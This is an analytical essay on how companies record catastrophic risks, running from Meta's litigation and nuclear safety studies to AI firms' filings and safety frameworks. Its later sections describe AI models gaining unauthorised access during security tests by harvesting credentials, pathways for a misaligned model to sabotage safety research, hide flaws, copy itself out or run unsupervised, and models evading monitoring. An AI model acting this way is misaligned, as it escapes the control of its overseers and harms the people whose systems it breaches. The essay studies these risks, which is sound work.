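The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company had misled consumers about harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram. During the case, Meta handed over four documents, then reclaimed them as privileged. The documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, are messages in which Meta's researchers described advice from its lawyers. Meta already faced related lawsuits at the time.

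Judge Yvonne Williams read all four. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

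Williams ruled in October 2025 that the privilege did not apply. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, but expressly did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling, calling the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

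Two California courts then considered the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. The table's reasons for their decisions come from the brief by the Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which supports Meta but quotes both rulings.

| Court | Are the documents privileged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Superior Court, October 2025 | No | Probable cause that Meta used legal advice to obscure its liability |
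| Federal court in Northern California, January 2026 | Yes | No showing that Meta destroyed the research; the versions from before and after the advice both exist |
| California state court in Los Angeles, January 2026 | Yes | Lawyers may advise on the direction and publication of research if nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation |
| D.C. Court of Appeals, July 2026 | Left the first ruling in place | No "clear and indisputable error" |

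The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, who denied destroying evidence. Williams had declined to consider such statements and refused to reconsider her order (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). The D.C. appeal tested only for a clear and indisputable mistake (case summary, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so it did not settle which courts were right.

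The California courts' reasoning makes sense for a trial, because the plaintiffs can obtain both versions of a study and compare them. But an executive who relies on a risk register normally sees only the final version, and wouldn't know that an earlier draft had described the danger more fully. If a lawyer persuades the company not to do a study, there are no versions to compare, and the Los Angeles ruling specifically protects advice about a client's future research.

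The question came up again in the federal litigation, over a slide deck that Meta's in-house lawyers had urged employees to change. A magistrate judge kept the lawyers' messages privileged but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Plaintiffs could then see how the deck had changed but not the reasons for the changes.

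Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta employee who researched its virtual reality products, has made broader claims. He told a US Senate committee in 2025 that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into harm to children. When state attorneys general wanted to use his testimony in their suit against Meta, the federal judge refused to grant the company a broad privilege ruling. But she also questioned whether testimony about virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media, the Daily Journal reports.

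The four documents are the strongest evidence so far that lawyers at a large technology company tried to shape internal descriptions of harm. They concern research on teenagers, not a risk register or a catastrophe, and no court has found that Meta hid or destroyed the results. But they show how fear of liability can affect a record before a risk officer has anything to score.

### Lawsuits against AI chatbot companies

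Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to reveal some internal information about AI companies, but much of it first becomes public as allegations. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to release the model ahead of a competitor. OpenAI denies causing the death and says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

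If the parents are right about the monitoring, OpenAI had a system that detected and scored a danger, but had not made the score trigger any intervention. That is the most serious failing in a risk register. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which records to quote.

Many such cases end before a court rules on the allegations. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that suit and several others. A settlement produces no court finding about what the companies knew and can keep their files out of public view.

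These suits also concern harm to individual users, because a person generally has to be harmed before anyone can sue for damages. They might reveal how an AI company handles warnings about suicide, but they are much less likely to reveal how its board ranks the risk from a pathogen or a misaligned model, unless one has already hurt someone.

### Why the opened files are a biased sample

Investigators read BP's register because the well blew out. If another oil company had ranked a blowout as the top risk in its register and prevented one, no presidential commission would have published the entry. Court cases add another bias because plaintiffs look for the most damaging documents and defendants withhold what they can.

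Records opened after disasters can make bad registers look more common than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have registers that leave out their worst danger, and the other 80 have good ones. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second have a disaster over ten years, that averages 2 disasters in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Investigators who opened the files after each disaster would find a bad register in about 56% of them, although only 20% of companies had one.

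The opened files could also make companies look better than they are. A company with an empty register may avoid disaster for decades, especially if the danger it ignores is very rare, and investigators and courts will have no reason to open its records in that time. The cases show that a large company with detailed risk policies can still leave deaths out of a register, but not how often this happens.

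Hindsight also makes a missing safety entry look like an obvious cause after a well has blown out. Many wells that never had an accident might have the same gap in their registers, in which case the missing entry would explain less than it seems to. Neither report on Macondo compares its register with those of other wells.

### How nuclear operators came to write down their worst accidents

US nuclear power is a counter-example that did not depend on an accident at each company. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the *Reactor Safety Study* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Because a reactor core had never melted at a large commercial plant in the United States, the team estimated the chance of a meltdown by breaking the accident into steps that engineers knew more about. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency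 cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Adding up the rates for all the known routes gives the total estimate.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that is a 0.5% chance each year, the same chance as the imaginary AI catastrophe that scored only 5 out of 25 on a risk matrix. The nuclear engineers used the estimate to find out which failures contributed most, rather than reducing it to a rating of 1. They concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the large pipe break that had worried regulators.

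A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident revived interest in the study's method because it began with the kind of small failure Rasmussen's team had warned about. In 1988 the NRC asked the operators of every licensed nuclear plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a version of this method.

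Several conditions made such candour easier than it was at GM or Meta. Every plant had to answer the same request, so a frank operator did not stand out, and the request came from the agency that controlled their licences. Engineers agreed on what counted as the disaster and had failure records for the pumps and valves involved. Plaintiffs also had less use for a damaging memo, because victims of the most serious accidents do not have to prove negligence under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended. Compensation for a major accident comes from insurance and a pool that all reactor operators pay into, up to a limit.

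AI developers have few of these advantages. A regulator could send them all the same request, but nobody has decades of failure records for AI model safeguards, and experts disagree about what a loss of control would look like. An analysis that breaks a catastrophe into steps can also miss a route nobody thought of, and this is more likely with a new technology than with a familiar one such as a pump.

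Companies don't always act on a written estimate either. In 2008 engineers at the Japanese utility TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, far above the height the plant was prepared for. Managers asked for more study and did not raise the defences. In March 2011 a wave of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

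## What companies tell investors about AI risk

US companies with publicly traded shares describe their main risks every year, whereas courts and investigators open a company's files only after something has gone wrong. These descriptions appear in the risk factors section of the 10-K, the annual report that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. A company that leaves out or misdescribes a significant risk may face an SEC penalty or a shareholder lawsuit, and its executives could face criminal charges.

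### AI in 30,000 annual reports

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched over 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) from more than 7,000 companies for the years 2020 to 2024. They looked for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found about 50,700 different sentences that mentioned AI. Of the 385 matches they checked by hand, only two were not about AI.

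The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The 2024 share was about seven times the share in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, the 2024 reports averaged only 2.7 sentences on AI risk per company.

More companies now describe AI as a risk than as part of their business. For 2024, 26% mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business description, while 7% did the reverse. A bank or property company that mentions AI only as a risk is probably more worried about a rival's AI, a hacker's AI or a new law than about any system of its own. The SEC has also fined companies for "AI-washing", or making exaggerated or misleading claims about their AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think these fines may help explain the gap, because it has become riskier for companies to boast about AI than to warn about it.

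Companies can write more about a risk without improving the quality of their disclosure. They wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, for example, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved.

### How the researchers sorted the warnings

To find out which risks companies had in mind, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 of the 2024 reports. They chose the companies in three groups:

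- 20 companies at random, from various industries and of various sizes
- the 10 largest listed US technology companies by market value
- 20 companies at random from those that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time and did not mention it as part of their business

These reports had 495 sentences about AI. The researchers discarded headings and remarks such as "we use AI", which left 444. Two researchers independently read a sample and defined four categories: legal, competitive, reputational and "societal". They subdivided the societal category using a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that draws on more than 60 earlier lists of AI risks. Two researchers then each labelled every sentence independently, using more than one label where needed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

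The labelers agreed on 82% of the competitive labels and on at least 90% of the labels in each other category. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.60 for competitive risks and between 0.75 and 0.82 for the rest, so the competitive category is the least certain.

| Average sentences per report | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
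|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Companies new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Overall | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The averages are hard to reconcile with the sample size. Fifty reports with 11 legal sentences each would contain 550, but the researchers labelled only 444 sentences in total. They may have averaged over only the reports that raised a given kind of risk, or counted a sentence once for each sub-label. The ranking of the categories is more reliable than the averages, because legal risks come first and competitive risks second in all three groups.

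The "societal" label also covers sentences that may be about the company's own losses. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that cyberattacks would become more frequent as attackers adopted AI, presumably because it was worried about attacks on itself. The IT company Cognizant wrote that testing AI for safety, accuracy and bias requires heavy investment that could reduce its profit margins. Both sentences concern something that can hurt the public, but neither mentions the public's losses. The societal column therefore probably overstates how much these companies told investors about harm to outsiders.

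In the 50 annual reports, the researchers found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities, job losses caused by AI, its environmental harm or the risks of many AI systems interacting. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were in the sample, and all three have published frontier safety frameworks about dangerous capabilities (Alphabet through its subsidiary Google DeepMind). These companies had therefore probably considered the danger, even though their annual reports didn't mention it.

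When the largest technology companies did mention harm to society, they often attributed it to other people's misuse of AI and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the technology. Meta, for example, told investors it might have no insight into or control over what third parties do with the technology. Much of the language was vague enough to fit almost any company, although the researchers did not measure how much. They suspect that fear of liability discourages companies from admitting the limits of their systems.

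### Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the public for the first time files a prospectus, which also needs a risk factors section. The sample of 50 included no company whose main business is frontier AI, so the first prospectus from such a company drew a lot of curiosity in advance. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would word the possibility of ending civilisation. One of Anthropic's researchers had just put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The website The State of AI expected "a translation", in which the company would present catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability.

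Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or about 28%. The equivalent section for SpaceX, an AI rival and customer of Anthropic, took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%.

The length of a company's risk section alone is weak evidence of candour about catastrophes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives word counts for several technology listings. Anthropic's risk section is the longest at 69,800 words, but the second longest, at 50,400, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Meta's had 15,600. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who noted that companies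 going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's are ordinary, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers or paying for computing power it turns out not to need.

Anthropic tells investors in its SEC filing that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Anthropic also says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

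The prospectus is also fairly specific about misalignment. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work, introduce weaknesses into the training of later models or operate outside the company's controls. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives from some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". By contrast, the sample register by Gomez and colleagues has no row for misalignment.

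Some disclosures describe past incidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

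### How a public harm becomes a business harm

The translation that The State of AI predicted is easiest to see in a passage Ortutay quotes about increasingly autonomous AI. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems act with less human oversight and might take harmful actions on a large scale.
2. A serious safety incident occurs, perhaps at another developer.
3. The AI industry's reputation suffers, the public turns against it and governments respond with sweeping rules.
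4. These reactions "could adversely affect our business".

If a rival's model helped someone release a pathogen that killed 50,000 people, the deaths would enter at the second step as part of "a significant safety incident", and the loss at the fourth step would consist of lost customers and the cost of new rules. The passage would describe five deaths or five million in the same way, provided the public and governments reacted. If investigators never discovered that the attacker had used AI, there might be no reaction and therefore no loss to Anthropic.

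Describing harms as risks to investors can even make a public benefit count as a loss. If governments responded to the attack by banning the release of similar models for a year, the ban might prevent a second attack, but investors would still count it as part of the damage to the company.

Other parts of the prospectus work in a similar way.

| What might happen | What it might cost Anthropic |
|---|---|
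| Models improve faster than the company can build safety measures | More safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation |
| Data centres strain land, water and electricity supplies | New requirements or charges that limit its business |
| An AI catastrophe causes more harm than insurers can cover | Losses that its insurance would not pay |
| The company speaks publicly about AI's dangers | Opponents use its statements against it in court |

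The warning about insurance comes closest to indicating the size of a catastrophe. Anthropic says that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover one. This suggests that the company has very large losses in mind, although it gives no figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover even a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

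The prospectus also includes harms to people outside the company. Anthropic writes that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that "harm society", and its sentence about existential risk is about humanity. It states these harms plainly, but a company has no reason to measure them in a prospectus, because an investor's loss is capped, as the company's is in Shavell's argument. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 in November, so someone who bought one at that price can lose at most $83.

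A warning about extinction can't help someone decide whether to invest, because an AI-caused extinction would kill people who declined to buy the shares along with the shareholders. The State of AI wrote that such a statement might be either "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error", and both descriptions have some merit. Because avoiding the shares offers no protection, their price is also poor evidence of how seriously investors took the danger. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. Investors could have paid that price whether they believed the warnings or dismissed them as boilerplate.

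### How readers judged the prospectus

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about technology that its maker may find harder and harder to control. The incidents and the admissions about measuring alignment support this, as does a comparison with the 50 annual reports from 2024, none of which mentioned dangerous capabilities. But a company also protects itself from lawsuits by disclosing a lot. Shareholders have sued other companies for failing to warn them properly about AI, and they would find it harder to sue one that had warned them about almost everything. The 93 pages could therefore reflect candor, legal caution or both.

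Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot", treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

Anthropic's wording supports the last criticism. The company tells investors that "concerns have been raised", including by its own people, that AI could end humanity, but it does not say that it believes this itself. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only the sentence about existential risk would not guess that his estimate was so high. The criticism applies less to the statements about weapons and about misaligned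 models in Anthropic's own research, which are direct and describe the company's models rather than other people's concerns.

The indirect wording may come from the company's lawyers, because a company can add to its legal exposure by disclosing too little or too much about a danger in a prospectus, as in a register. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicts that plaintiffs will cite the phrase about existential risks in litigation. Anthropic seems to expect something similar, since it warns investors that its public statements on AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". "Concerns have been raised" is a sensible compromise, because it warns investors without committing the company to a belief. It offers only partial protection, because Anthropic also says that some of the concern comes from within the company.

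In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power. But Chakravorti objects that it presents them as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

Chakravorti offers a public alternative, the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. At the end of October 2026 it had 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports. It ranks risks by severity and records whether a remedy is ready and who suffered the losses, whereas corporate registers usually treat the company as the party that loses.

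However, the register is meant for people who have "already borne AI's costs", so it probably covers catastrophes no better than a prospectus does. Investigations and court files can document harm to a person wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, one of Chakravorti's examples, but not harm from a pandemic that hasn't happened. A public register built from evidence of past harm would fill a gap in what companies disclose, but mostly for harms that are common and fairly small.

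Chakravorti also wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider other people's interests as well as the shareholders'. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti thinks its disclosures so far describe effort more than results. The new statement would have to explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, by Chakravorti's count, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in people who leave their work to a machine.

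Some of the harms Chakravorti would add have little to do with Anthropic. The Dutch fraud algorithm was in use before Claude existed, and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content did so for OpenAI's ChatGPT. It would be difficult to attribute harms to particular developers when many companies contribute to the same trend. The statement would also be public, and the company expects its words to be quoted in court, so its lawyers would have the same reasons as before to keep it vague.

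These readers disagree less than their verdicts suggest, because each compares the prospectus with something different. Mills compares it with what other companies have told investors, and by that standard it is remarkably frank. Mowshowitz compares it with how dangerous the technology is, and Chakravorti compares it with the harm AI does to people who own no shares. A prospectus could easily do well on the first comparison and badly on the other two.

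### What a filing can reveal about the internal register

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that companies only have to disclose risks that matter to their business or investors, so wider harms may go unmentioned. The law would therefore produce the emphasis on lawsuits and competitors regardless of what managers worry about in private.

Two AI developers with very different internal risk registers could give investors almost identical risk factors. One register might rank a pathogen scenario first, while the other lists only lawsuits and fines. Lawyers at both companies would draft the risk factors by asking what could cost investors money, and they would read each other's filings and fear the same plaintiffs. An outsider would then have no good way to tell from the filings which developer had which register.

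A specific disclosure is more informative than the general slant of a company's filings. Somebody must have investigated and recorded the incident before Anthropic could describe the model that collected credentials. Such a statement also deserves more trust than a press release because a company can be punished for misleading investors. It shows that people at the company knew of the danger, though not how they ranked it. A missing disclosure is much weaker evidence, as the annual reports of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft show.

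Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives another reason not to treat the risk factors as a copy of the internal register. Its cover page states that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As with OpenAI's mission, these objectives would change the register only if staff used them to score impact, and the prospectus doesn't show whether they do.

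A risk factor also differs from a register entry in that a company doesn't have to give it a likelihood, an owner or a rule for stopping a release. The same list of risk factors can include both local opposition to data centres and human extinction. A developer might record all of those details in its register but leave them out of its prospectus, because investors wouldn't have to act on them.

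## What AI developers' safety frameworks and risk reports track

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks and risk reports resemble risk register entries much more than their securities filings do, because they describe specific catastrophes and who decides what to do about them. These documents are the best evidence against the view that developers track only legal exposure, and Anthropic's are among the most detailed.

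### The catastrophes Anthropic describes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers four threats:

- A model significantly helps someone with a basic technical education to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
- A well-funded team uses a model in place of a rare expert to create a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
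- A misaligned model that people rely on heavily carries out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models automate research, or speed it up so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly.

The list includes no lawsuits, fines or loss of reputation. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and that it addresses the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The list has gaps. It has no row for a large cyberattack, although Gomez and colleagues gave one a score of 15 in their sample register and Anthropic's own models have broken into real systems during tests.

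Sabotage would be especially hard to enter in an ordinary register because it causes harm later and indirectly. For example, a model that helps train its successor might weaken the successor's safety tests. Nobody would be hurt at the time, and if a disaster followed two years later, the company might never connect it to the sabotage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks this threat into eight pathways, and an assessor could look for evidence of each. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It could hide flaws in code or training data that help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without supervision. It could interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

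### Who decides, and what Anthropic can waive

Under the policy, Anthropic's staff draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

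Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if its competitors don't. Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations: when it clearly leads its competitors, and when it has not contained catastrophic risk but has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have. Neither commitment would apply if a careless rival were just behind.

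Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the policy no longer works like a register entry with a rule for stopping, as the first version did. It is now closer to an entry whose owner must explain in public why the company is continuing. Anthropic remains free to pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so in other situations.

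The triggers also depend on definitions the company can revise. Anthropic would treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July it clarified that the second test concerns acceleration in progress as a whole. AI tools that only offset a slowdown would not meet it, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits this has been difficult to define.

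Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised both the dropped commitments and the compliance document that Anthropic wrote alongside the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his complaint that the compliance document is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic describes sabotage by internal models most fully in a voluntary policy and largely omits it from the document it wrote for legal purposes. A company that tracked dangers only because the law required it would do the reverse, but this pattern does fit the prediction that companies avoid binding statements about danger.

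### Three other frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition counts harm to everyone and is clearer than Anthropic's references to existential threats. But OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet several conditions, including being measurable. It put several forms of misalignment, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards, in a separate group that it studied without setting thresholds.

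Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, includes levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to evade human control, but describes this part as exploratory. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025), Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, concentrated instead on problems that customers might meet in ordinary use, such as insecure code and discriminatory output. It was sceptical of thresholds for hypothetical catastrophes.

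| | Scenarios | What triggers action | Who decides | What the company can waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Capability thresholds and regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The industry-wide recommendations, if it would have to follow them alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" or "critical" capability | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Some safeguards, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
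| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control | Tests that warn of a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Some measures, if other developers do not adopt similar ones |
| Cohere, February 2025 | Mostly failures and misuse in business settings | Poor results in tests before launch | Company leadership | It set no catastrophic threshold that it could waive |

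Cohere's document resembles an ordinary product-risk register. The company had some reason for this, since its models were less capable than those of the largest developers. Publishing a framework therefore doesn't mean that a company tracks catastrophes. Developers also revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Outside experts have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, said which capabilities would make them pause development, or searched systematically for unknown dangers. A company that combined the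 best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The researchers work with SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes its own risk management design, so a framework with different priorities would probably score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy. But a risk officer would expect any register to include a risk tolerance and a rule for pausing, which were two of the main things missing.

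### How the documents compare with a register

Anthropic's policy and risk reports contain most of the fields in a standard register entry, but often in a different form.

| Register field | Anthropic's equivalent |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Four threats, with eight pathways for misalignment |
| Likelihood | Words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" |
| Impact | A description, such as consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 |
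| Measures | Current safeguards, plus a public roadmap of planned ones |
| Residual risk | A rating for each threat, such as "low" |
| Owner | Two executives for the whole policy |
| Review | Every three to six months, and sooner for a much more capable model |

The policy does not define words such as "low" numerically. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 0.1% chance per year means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, and a 1% chance means 100,000. Two assessors could both call the risk low even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic must also explain in each report whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, so it could accept a risk that it rated higher than "low".

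Anthropic clearly meets the first of the four conditions set out earlier for tracking a harm, because it names the scenarios. It mostly meets the second, because it is concerned with damage to the world and not to the company. We can't judge the third, whether a catastrophe can outrank ordinary entries, from a document that contains only catastrophes. The fourth condition requires a signal that leads a named person to stop something. Anthropic names the people, but since February it has given them much more freedom in how they respond.

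The risk reports include information that a company would hide if it cared only about its legal position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found several of the August disclosures alarming but noted that Anthropic did not have to make them. They included unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that pressured models to write reasoning that would earn good grades, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, adds that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. During those months, any estimate of residual risk that assumed the classifiers worked would have been too low. Anthropic has since revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

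### How Anthropic arrived at a rating of "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It argues for this rating by dividing misalignment into three types and considering how likely each is to exist, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would stop it.

| Type of misalignment | Existence and harm | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
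| Known from past behaviour | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

In the second row, Anthropic is less sure that it could contain a model that was secretly hostile nearly all the time, so it relies on such a model being very unlikely to exist. Part of the evidence is that nobody has seen one, which is good evidence only if a hostile model would have been noticed. Anthropic therefore begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around its monitoring and tests. If this claim is wrong, several of the others weaken too. Anthropic lists it first among the limitations of its own assessment.

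The risk report handles this kind of common failure better than a standard register does because readers can see which claim the others depend on.

### What METR found when it checked the rating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

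The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgements are consistent. If a model couldn't carry out serious sabotage even if it tried, the risk is low whether or not anyone knows its tendencies. If a more capable model could, the same evidence would no longer justify the same rating. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that an early case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations" and expects later ones to need evidence about monitoring and the model's tendencies. According to METR's reviewers, that evidence is the weaker part of the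 case.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a rare direct comparison between what an AI developer wrote for its own staff and what it published. The rating was the same in both versions, but a risk register entry based on the public one would have overstated how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic's permitted reasons for redacting include trade secrets and public safety, so the withheld examples don't show that it was hiding something embarrassing.

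METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating for automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A November follow-up, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

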